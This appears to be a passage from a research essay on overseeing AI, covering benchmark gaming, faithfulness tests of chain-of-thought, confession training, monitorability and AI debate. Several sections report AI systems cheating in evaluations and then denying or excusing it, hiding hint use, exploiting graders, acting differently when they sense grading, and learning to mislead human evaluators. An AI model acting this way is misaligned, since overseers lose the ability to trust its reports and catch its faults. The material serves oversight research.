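In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from about two million of these contests. They found that some developers had entered many unreleased versions of a model at once and could choose to publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4.

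Every score includes some luck because it rests on a limited number of votes, so a developer that picks its highest score is partly picking the luckiest one. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The site's operator, Arena, replied that the margins of error overlap and the gap is statistical noise. Arena is right, but a developer with many private scores to choose from benefits from this noise. If the margin of error is about 20 points either way and the errors are independent, the highest score among 27 identical models will be about 20 points too high on average.

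Some of the paper's larger claims are shaky. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing and reported about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objects that such figures depend on how much the simulated scores vary, which it says the researchers chose arbitrarily. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply, estimates an effect about a tenth as large. Arena's own figure is a gain of about 11 points from 50 versions after 3,000 votes. The gain shrinks considerably with more votes, because luck affects each score less.

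Arena also argues that private testing benefits everyone by helping developers find their best model. This is a fair point when a higher score reflects a better model, but the score may instead reflect a closer fit to the site. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data from the site, its win rate on a test of similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that this test has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it is poor evidence about human votes.

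Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the site, and Arena was defending its ranking. They also disagree about how open private testing was to developers. Arena says it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer may take part, but Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic labs and suspect that only some developers knew about the option.

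Arena promised to mark a released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes, if its developer had tested more than ten versions at the same time. This corrects well for lucky scores, since the developer did not use the new votes to choose which version to release. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score permanently, which would also show readers how many versions a developer had tried.

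### Who had the answers to FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had scored 2%, according to *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*. The public learned only then that OpenAI had supported the test's creation. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the research organisation Epoch AI later explained that it had written 300 problems on commission from OpenAI, which owned them and had the solutions to all but a planned set of 50.

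Many of the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems had not known that OpenAI funded it. They had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided shared online editors so that the answers would not leak, according to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied there that its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. One contributor doubted that even a written agreement would help much, and asked how anyone would check that OpenAI had kept to it.

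Commenters pointed out that a developer with the answers can benefit without training on them, by running many experimental models on the problems and keeping whichever changes raise the score. OpenAI denied that it had used the problems to guide the development of o3. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing the model on problems OpenAI had not seen, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports. Epoch AI was still preparing those problems.

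Two FrontierMath scores for a smaller model, o3-mini, show how much a result can depend on who runs the test. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that OpenAI's figure was 32% and Epoch AI's was 11%. The same post notes that OpenAI seemed to give the model more computing time, tools and, in some experiments, more than one try. These differences could explain part of the gap, which does not mean that anyone cheated. The scores are long out of date, but developers still have to choose such conditions whenever they test a model.

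Although OpenAI provided funding, its agreement left Epoch AI free to test any model on the problems and publish the scores, so readers could see the 11% as well as the 32%.

### Developers that set their own safety thresholds

A developer usually wants its model to score high in mathematics, but may want it to score low on a test of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards if its model can complete at least half of 40 hacking tasks. The model completes 14 (35%) with one try at each task and 24 (60%) with five tries. If the developer has designed the test to allow only one try, it can truthfully report 35% and release the model without the safeguards, even though a determined criminal would try more than once.

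Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that leading developers have tied their release decisions to their own capability thresholds. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025. Most such efforts were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of these practices into law. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the regulator sets the standard for approval, but a developer with its own threshold sets that standard as well as choosing the test.

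None of this shows that developers choose weak tests on purpose. But outsiders cannot tell from a published score whether a developer has done so, unless they also know how many tries, which tools and how much computing time the model had.

Hiring an outside evaluator may not remove the problem. Dave and colleagues point out that evaluators can have conflicts of interest if they take money from the developers they evaluate or sell them other services. Some evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independent work, covering access to models, pay that depends on the outcome, and when an evaluator should step aside.

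Keeping the questions secret is only a partial remedy. Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 tests. Hiding the questions and their weights brought scores closer to customers' actual satisfaction on most tests, but further from it on a few. A secret test can still give too much weight to abilities that matter little. The simulation relies on many simplifying assumptions, and Dave and colleagues present its results as hypotheses.

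### What developers' knowledge justifies

Developers can reply that they know best where their systems fail, because they have watched them throughout training and seen what goes wrong when their own staff use them. An outsider with a few weeks and a standard set of questions could easily miss a weakness that the company's engineers already know about.

This is a good reason to let developers propose tests, but not to let them veto tests, set the pass mark or withhold results. Boeing's ten-second simulator result was the sort of knowledge an outsider lacks, but it didn't help the FAA because Boeing could withhold it.

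An overseer can treat a developer's advice differently depending on whom it helps. If a developer warns that its safeguards weaken in long conversations, the warning is against its own interest, and the overseer can simply add a test of long conversations. If the developer says that a test is unfair, it may be right, but the overseer should ask for the raw records before dropping the test. A developer could also propose a hundred easy tests so that the average hides one bad result. The overseer can prevent this by reporting each result separately.

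Developers will volunteer fewer weaknesses if each one becomes a public failure. Singh and colleagues accept that developers can have valid reasons to test privately during development, provided that all the scores are eventually published. Overseers could also be more lenient about a weakness the developer reported than about one it left for the evaluator to find.

Evaluators also need incentives to report accurately. The Gujarat bonuses rewarded auditors whose readings matched a second measurement, whether the readings were good or bad for the plant. An AI evaluator's pay could similarly depend on whether another team can reproduce its findings. Checking those findings would be harder than re-measuring smoke, because two competent teams may disagree about whether an answer was dangerous.

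Developers could still fund the evaluations through a levy, while a separate body chose and paid the evaluators. This would probably cost more than letting developers hire their own. The assigned auditors in Gujarat received nearly twice what plants had been paying, but the regulator had considered the cheaper audits useless for enforcement.

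## What AI systems say about their own reasoning and work

Asking an AI system to account for itself takes almost no effort. A user can ask why it chose an answer, read its *chain of thought* (the text a model writes while reasoning, before its answer) or its summary of a finished job, or ask whether it broke any rules. In each case, the system under oversight writes the evidence used to judge it.

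### Explanations and approval

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested the long-held hope that explanations would help users spot an AI's mistakes. The study gave people an AI adviser about as accurate as they were. The adviser improved their results, but adding its explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

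Explanations that make a user more likely to accept an adviser's answers, right or wrong, can reduce her total mistakes while making her worse at the job of stopping wrong answers. Suppose the adviser is right on 80 of 100 questions, and its explanations lead her to accept six more of the right answers and four more of the wrong ones. She may make two fewer mistakes overall, because most of the advice was good, but she also lets through four more wrong answers.

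Training on approval could strengthen this effect, because it favours whatever people accept. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for it in two small models. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a system on people's scores.) They trained the models using automatic stand-ins for human approval, then had people judge outputs from before and after training. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it.

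For programming, the stand-in was whether the program passed the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this stand-in because people in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests for each program.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, scored by a model of general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
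| Questions, scored by a model of judgments on this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, scored by the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness hardly changed with training. Evaluators tried just as hard when judging the trained models, using their full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on the programs than before. On the questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test an evaluator wrote.

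*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later attempt by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll to reproduce part of this work, casts doubt on it. They examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages short. In 86–88% of examples, the model could not have worked out the answer from what remained. The model that scored its arguments was never given the passage. When Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two question-answering set-ups with full passages, a newer base model and other fixes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

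They did not repeat the human study. They also found that the newer model did not show the original problem even when they put the cuts back, although it learned little, so the first result may depend partly on the older model. The figures in the table are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary training does to explanations. But they fit the informed oversight problem well, because a model that could not find the truth got better at sounding right when it was scored by a judge that could not check it. The criticism applies less to the programming result, though the training had also cut off roughly a third of those problems, and a tight limit on solution length may have encouraged dense code.

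### Planting a hint

A persuasive explanation may still be a true account of how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its answer. Researchers cannot usually observe those reasons directly, so they plant one:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
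3. If the model switches to C, they take it that the hint influenced the answer.
4. They check whether the chain of thought admits relying on the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which the model's reasoning credits the hint. If 100 answers switch and the reasoning credits the hint in 40, the rate is 40%.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, before developers trained models specifically to reason at length. They found that models followed cues such as a suggested answer, then gave other reasons for their answers. In 2025 Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the test to models with that training. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted using the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they did so more often but mentioned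 it less than 2% of the time.

Young ran the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, they admitted it in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more faithful. The kind of hint mattered a great deal, and so did the method of judging:

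| Hint | Admitted, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Admitted, according to a keyword search backed by three AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question include this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

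The keyword search counted phrases such as "the professor said" as an admission wherever they appeared, while Sonnet also had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. The gap in the second row suggests that models often mention the professor and then present the answer as their own work. That would be a very pure case of framing, since the reasoning includes what the professor said but doesn't treat it as a reason for the answer.

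In 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated the test on thirty models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Anthropic had reported in its system cards that newer Claude models used planted hints much less, "in some settings essentially not at all", and that it therefore had no workable test of faithfulness. Redwood found that every Claude model it tried still followed hints, although the newer ones followed wrong hints less often than the models in the 2025 paper. An Anthropic researcher had told Redwood about the mistake in the system cards. Readers of the cards would have had no reason to suspect it, because it is ordinary for a developer to report that a test no longer works.

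Redwood also found that all thirty models were more likely to admit following a hint when the hint was wrong than when it was right, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap arose because models sometimes solve a question on a second try without needing the hint. When Redwood dropped the questions where this happened, a gap of 19 points remained. If the pattern holds outside multiple-choice tests, models are least likely to tell a reviewer about the shortcuts that produced good-looking results.

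### How much the rates can tell an overseer

These figures don't support a claim of progress from 25% or 39% in 2025 to about 70% in 2026. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, which the 2025 paper had also tested. His hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier to mention. Redwood also got a much higher figure for this model than the 2025 paper when Claude Opus 4.8 judged the transcripts, but a figure close to the original when the older Claude 3 Opus judged the same transcripts. There is no answer key to show which judge is right.

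The test can also count a model as failing to disclose an influence that never occurred. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a model that gives the hinted answer might have given it anyway. Suppose 100 answers switch to the hinted option, but 20 would have switched without the hint because the model's answers vary between runs. If the model admits using the hint in 60 of the other 80 cases, its true disclosure rate is 75%, but the test measures 60%. The 2025 paper adjusted for chance, but Redwood's check on repeated answers showed that the adjustment was incomplete for correct hints.

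In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the hint test itself. A model's computation is spread over a huge number of operations, so any account of it in a few sentences has to leave things out. An account that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete without being unfaithful. In three small models, the hint test classed at least 80% of the relevant explanations as unfaithful, but many of those explanations did affect the answers. For example, when Zaman and Srivastava replaced the reasoning with three dots, the model often changed its answer.

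With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations for the same question mentioned the professor reached nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Generating more explanations made little difference when the hints were in hidden data or visual marks.

The distinction is useful to anyone who studies how models work, but it is less reassuring to an overseer, who usually sees only one explanation. If each explanation had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, a set of 16 would contain at least one mention about 89% of the time, but a single explanation would omit the professor 87% of the time. Whether the omission comes from compression or something worse, the overseer doesn't learn what changed the answer. She can, however, ask an AI system for 16 accounts of the same decision and compare them, which would be harder to do with a human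 adviser.

### Summaries of reasoning and of finished work

Most users read only the final answer, which can leave out what the chain of thought includes. Young searched both for words that referred to the hint that had changed the answer. On average, about 87.5% of the chains of thought contained such words, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. A keyword search is crude, however, and a short answer naturally omits most of the reasoning behind it.

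Outsiders cannot read the original reasoning of many leading models. In Redwood's study, the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models showed only a summary, so Redwood's figures for them measure the model and the summary together. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints fairly often and rarely mentioned them, while the older GPT-5 had been fairly faithful. However, a summary could omit a passing reference to a hint. The developer decides how much of the reasoning outsiders see, so both the AI system and the company shape the overseer's evidence.

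Long jobs make it harder for overseers to do without summaries. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that agents produce intermediate steps and outputs faster than people can meaningfully review them. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, gives an example in which five cooperating agents had to find the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. To check one line of output against the full record, a person would have had to read a text as long as a research paper.

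Passi and Singh also did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do routine research. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate averages for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent's results fell within the permitted margin of error, so it would have passed an automatic check. But when the researchers looked at how it had worked, they found it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong."

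Suppose the agent had reported, accurately, that flies moved at 12 millimetres a second with the light on and 9 with it off. A reader would assume the figures came from all the flies. If the next group contained one unusually sluggish fly, the same method would give a badly wrong answer, and the summary would look just as tidy.

The laboratory's better checks relied on knowledge of flies. In another task, an agent had to label when each leg was on the ground. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong, whatever the agent has written about its method. Some errors don't show up in the plot. For example, two programming languages used in the work start counting from different numbers, and confusing them can shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looks right.

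These few cases come from one laboratory, so they cannot show how often agents take such shortcuts. But they illustrate why checking a summary's figures against the output may not be enough. The reviewer at the booking company could confirm every page speed and still not know that the agent had timed each page only once.

### Asking a model whether it cheated

An overseer who distrusts a summary can ask direct questions, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did for *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026). In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, within stated rules. AISI counted a model as cheating if it broke the rules or went outside the task, for example by searching the internet for a solution or attacking the software that ran the test. Every model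 it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time.

Models did not reliably report their attempts to cheat when AISI asked about them, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it. AISI thinks this could reflect genuine misunderstanding, and it uses "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive.

To answer "Did you cheat?", a model must both describe its actions and decide whether they count as cheating. A model that sincerely considers an attack on the test software allowed can answer "no". An overseer would do better to ask which computers the model connected to, compare the list with a log, and apply the rules herself. AISI found the cheating by examining full records of the models' reasoning and actions, with help from an automated monitor. The monitor may have missed some cases, so the true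 rates could be higher.

Reading the chain of thought did not settle the matter either. Models often cheated without reasoning about it. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much reasoning to write for each step, and it rarely wrote any for the step in which it cheated. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. That behaviour was a failure, but the reasoning was useful to the overseer. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the study because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

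### Models that recognise tests or help to build them

Giving a model tasks with known flaws is a poor way to check its reports if the model can tell it is being tested. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) finds that leading models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.

Being graded may affect how a model presents its work. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog summarising Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes coding exercises that strongly tempted models to exploit the grader. In about 24% of these training episodes, Anthropic's tools for inspecting the model's internals found signs that it was representing itself as being graded, though it almost never wrote this down. The code itself did not seem to change, but the model added more caveats, displays of openness and reminders that it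 was doing as the user had asked. The rate fell to about 3% in real use. If this second-hand summary is accurate, models produce a candid tone partly for graders, and an overseer should give it little weight.

Models also work on the tests used to evaluate them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, disclosed that staff under time pressure had used the model to debug the software for its own evaluations. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the general danger as a circular dependence. If AI systems help write the monitors, evaluators and logging systems that later oversee AI, those tools are no longer an independent safeguard.

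Asking a model to investigate only its failures can distort a result even if the model has no tendency to favour itself. Suppose a test has 200 questions and the model answers 120 correctly. The grading software wrongly fails ten good answers and wrongly passes ten bad ones, so the errors cancel out and the model gets the correct score of 60%. Staff then ask the model to look into the failures. It finds the ten good answers, fixes the grader and truthfully reports that it has corrected ten errors. The score rises to 65% because nobody asked the model to check the passes, and the ten bad answers still count as correct. Human engineers make this mistake too, and in both cases the remedy is to check a random sample of all the answers.

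In Redwood's study of faithfulness, AI did the measuring, and Redwood was unusually open about this. People designed nearly all the experiments, and an automated system ran them. The system skipped one of the two sets of questions and wrote instructions that nudged the AI judge towards calling models unfaithful when it was unsure. The researcher caught both problems. The biased instructions changed most results by less than one percentage point, but changed one model's by about four. The researcher spent 22 to 24 of the project's roughly 28 hours on the write-up, including fixing mistakes and trying to verify the results.

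### Why chain of thought is still worth reading

Hint tests understate how useful chain of thought is for many of the jobs an overseer cares about. A model can copy a professor's answer from a hint without writing anything down, because copying takes no working out. Harder tasks can require written steps. Most people can add 7 and 5 in their heads but need paper to multiply two four-digit numbers, and the paper shows their steps. If a model likewise needs the text to plan a complicated piece of misconduct, the plan is likely to appear there.

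OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) supports this view. It measures *monitorability*, or how well a monitor, usually a second AI, can predict some property of a model's behaviour from the available evidence. An account can omit some of the real reasons and still be good enough for such predictions. In 13 evaluations, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Reasoning about flattery was an exception in one test, where monitorability was very low.

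Follow-up questions also improved detection. OpenAI asked models, for example, whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way, and gave the monitor both the reply and the new chain of thought behind it. Asking repeatedly improved detection further. All of these gains were smaller when the monitor saw only the reply. OpenAI concluded that models were not forthcoming in their answers but revealed more in their reasoning. An outside evaluator who can ask questions but read only the replies therefore learns less than one who can also read the reasoning.

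OpenAI designed these evaluations and ran them mostly on its own models, so they have the weaknesses of any developer's tests. But the company had little to gain from reporting that its models' answers were less candid than their reasoning, and that finding agrees with Young's.

A model may be more candid in its chain of thought because developers often reward only its final answer, so it does not learn to write reasoning that pleases a reader. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* argues that models' limited ability to shape this text is reassuring. But developers can change these conditions. *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, considers a change to a model's algorithm that slightly improves its abilities but makes its reasoning much harder to read. It also notes that checking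 a model's reasoning step by step during training may improve safety, and that future research could show this benefit to be worth some loss of monitorability.

### Rewarding confessions

Another approach is to train the model's reports directly. OpenAI has trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a *confession*, a separate account of whether its answer followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depends only on honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so admitting a fault doesn't reduce the model's reward. This separation avoids the conflict that Saunders saw in rewarding actions and explanations together. OpenAI found that the model often confessed to faults it had concealed in its answer, and that training made its confessions modestly more honest.

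Confessions are a promising source of evidence because they are meant to report the faults that a flattering summary leaves out. But the grader has to be able to recognise a true confession, as with the explanations in Saunders's scheme. A model also has to identify a fault before it can confess to it. Many of the models in AISI's study described forbidden actions as allowed, so they might sincerely report no faults.

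### Which sources of evidence may weaken

The UK institute's *Loss of Oversight* (2026) is the broadest assessment of how long such evidence will last. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based it on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits, a literature review and their own analysis. They identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse.

| Source of evidence | Why it is useful now | What could weaken it |
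|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Models reason in readable text | Models that reason in internal states people can't read |
| Actions | Some harmful actions are obvious | Harmful actions that look ordinary |
| Behaviour in tests | Models have only a limited ability to game tests | Better recognition of tests |
| Memory and messages between agents | They are mostly text | Memory in formats people can't read, or learning that continues after release |
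| A model's internal activity | It does not depend on what the model chooses to write | Internal concepts that people can't interpret |
| Training for honesty | It can produce new evidence, such as confessions | Honesty that does not carry over from training to real use |

In Taylor's personal view, oversight today is "Not great, not terrible", since developers can usually catch a model that deliberately does something bad. He and his colleagues consider chain of thought the most informative source, but think it is under significant pressure. Methods for inspecting a model's internal activity are not yet mature enough to replace it, and honesty training is mostly at an early stage. These are forecasts based on expert judgment, and the experts disagreed about some of the most important ones, including whether models will stop reasoning in text and whether honesty learned in training will last.

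The most useful recommendation is that developers keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, and make sure that these sources would not fail for the same reasons as the ones they train on. If a developer penalises worrying passages in a model's chain of thought until they disappear, an overseer can't tell whether the model has stopped planning misconduct or stopped writing its plans down.

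## Opposed advisers and separately built AI overseers

Chains of thought, summaries and confessions come from the system under oversight. An overseer can also look for an adviser who gains by contradicting that system, much as a court hears lawyers for both sides.

### Why two advocates can be better than one investigator

The regulator in the earlier example treats silence about a safety test as a score of 50, so developers with scores of 20 and 40 say nothing. If a competitor also knows the score and can prove it, the competitor will publish scores of 20 and 40, because it gains whenever the regulator thinks less of the developer. The developer will publish anything higher. The regulator then learns every score without having to interpret silence. Milgrom and Roberts published this kind of result in 1986. Gentzkow and Kamenica give the condition for it, which is that some party must want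 the truth known, whatever it is.

Small changes to the example make it fail. A competitor that fears stricter rules for the whole industry may keep quiet about a bad score too. If the regulator cannot verify scores, the competitor can invent a bad one. An opponent also needs to have the score, which a small charity won't if the test costs $2 million to run. For competition to inform the overseer, the opponents therefore need truly opposed interests, comparable resources, and claims that the overseer can check.

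Milgrom and Roberts assumed that the parties already had the evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked how to get people to look for it. Suppose an overseer may tighten a rule, loosen it or leave it alone. Searching for evidence on either side costs $3,000 and succeeds 30% of the time. Evidence on only one side changes the rule, while evidence on both sides cancels out. The overseer cannot see how hard anyone searched, so she bases pay on what happens to the rule.

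A neutral investigator who gets a bonus whenever the rule changes has a 30% chance of earning it with one search. Searching on both sides raises this only to 42% (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), because the rule stays the same if he finds evidence for both. The second search costs him $3,000 and adds 12 percentage points to his chance of a bonus, so he gains from it only if the bonus is at least $25,000 (3,000/0.12). At that bonus, the overseer should expect to pay 0.42 × $25,000 = $10,500 for $6,000 of work. An investigator who found evidence on both sides could also earn the bonus by hiding the evidence for one of them.

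Suppose she instead hires two advocates and gives each a bonus only if the rule moves his way. If both search, each has a 21% chance of winning, so a bonus of about $14,300 is enough to get them to search, and she should expect to pay only $6,000 in total. If searches succeeded at least half the time, no bonus would persuade the neutral investigator to search on both sides, but the two advocates would still cover both.

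The overseer has to be able to promise payment by results. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) does not assume this. In its model, an expert may search less when he expects others to search, so an overseer can be better off with one biased expert than with several, even if the others have the opposite bias.

In lobbying, nobody makes sure that both sides take part. On just over half of the air-pollution rules that Wagner and colleagues studied, the EPA heard from industry but received no public-interest comments.

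### How AI debate works

An overseer of AI can create the missing opponent by running a second copy of the system, which also takes care of comparable resources. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems this way:

1. Two systems, Alice and Bob, see the same question and each give an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements to a human judge.
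3. The judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, and the process repeats with new questions.

After training, a user can simply take the answer and skip the debate.

Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument without hearing everything relevant to the choice. But because each side has picked its best reply at every step, the outcome is also evidence about the arguments they left out.

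This could let a judge settle questions that are far too big to check. Suppose Alice says there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

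A judge with limited time who checks one system's solutions can handle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. By judging a debate between perfect debaters, the same judge can handle PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, since human judges make mistakes and real debaters aren't perfect. The proposal depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

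Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. Like a lone lobbyist, the adviser knows more than the judge and has a side, and nobody else present gains by correcting him. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday chatbot use has the same structure, because a person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. Most experiments are harsher than everyday use, however, because they make the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time.

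### Experiments with stories the judge had not read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked human judges questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. The advisers had read the stories and could show the judges short, verified quotations. Most human advisers came from New York University's debate team, and GPT-4 replaced them in some sessions. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar questions with AI advisers selected for persuasiveness.

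| Experiment | Advisers | Judges | Correct after consultancy | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | AI | 54% | 76% |

Human consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than pairs of debaters did (402 characters against 362), and every quotation was genuine. But in 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In a debate, the opponent can quote the passage that the other side left out.

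The second row probably reflects how poor GPT-4 was at deceiving judges in 2023. When it argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time, more often than when it argued for the right one. Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. The GPT-4 result therefore gives little reason to rely on a single, much more capable adviser today.

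These experiments favour debate in one respect, because the judge needs the advisers to find out what the story says. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, where AI judges could see everything the advisers saw. Debate still beat consultancy on every task, but on the new tasks it was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

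Kenton and colleagues also studied consultants who chose which answer to defend. The consultants chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, but their right and wrong choices convinced the judges about equally. In the matching debates, the judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. An overseer could therefore make fewer mistakes overall by listening only to a system that is usually right than by hearing a debate, while missing more of the system's errors.

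### Debate in 2025 and 2026

Later experiments tested people who already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges assessed claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. Consultancy also made some judges more confident in wrong answers.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten subjects that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half of the judges started with a mistaken general belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. Tossing a coin would have produced just over half of the gain from debate, because those judges started below 50%.

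AI judges had mixed results in the same study. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. These results matter because developers can't have people judge every debate during training.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its version of debate, one AI system solves a programming or logic problem and a critic is free to agree or disagree, so neither has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. In three of five pairings of advisers and judges, adding the critic cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge tended to summarise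 the critic's objection instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. A critic that knows no more than the judge has little to add, and a judge that accepts the critic's claims without checking them is only relying on one more adviser.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference in that study, and a single independent critique provided most of the benefit. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which the strongest alternative to debate was a pair of consultants who argued for opposite answers. A reviewer with only one morning may gain almost as much from a second agent's page of objections as from a full debate.

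### Training with an opponent

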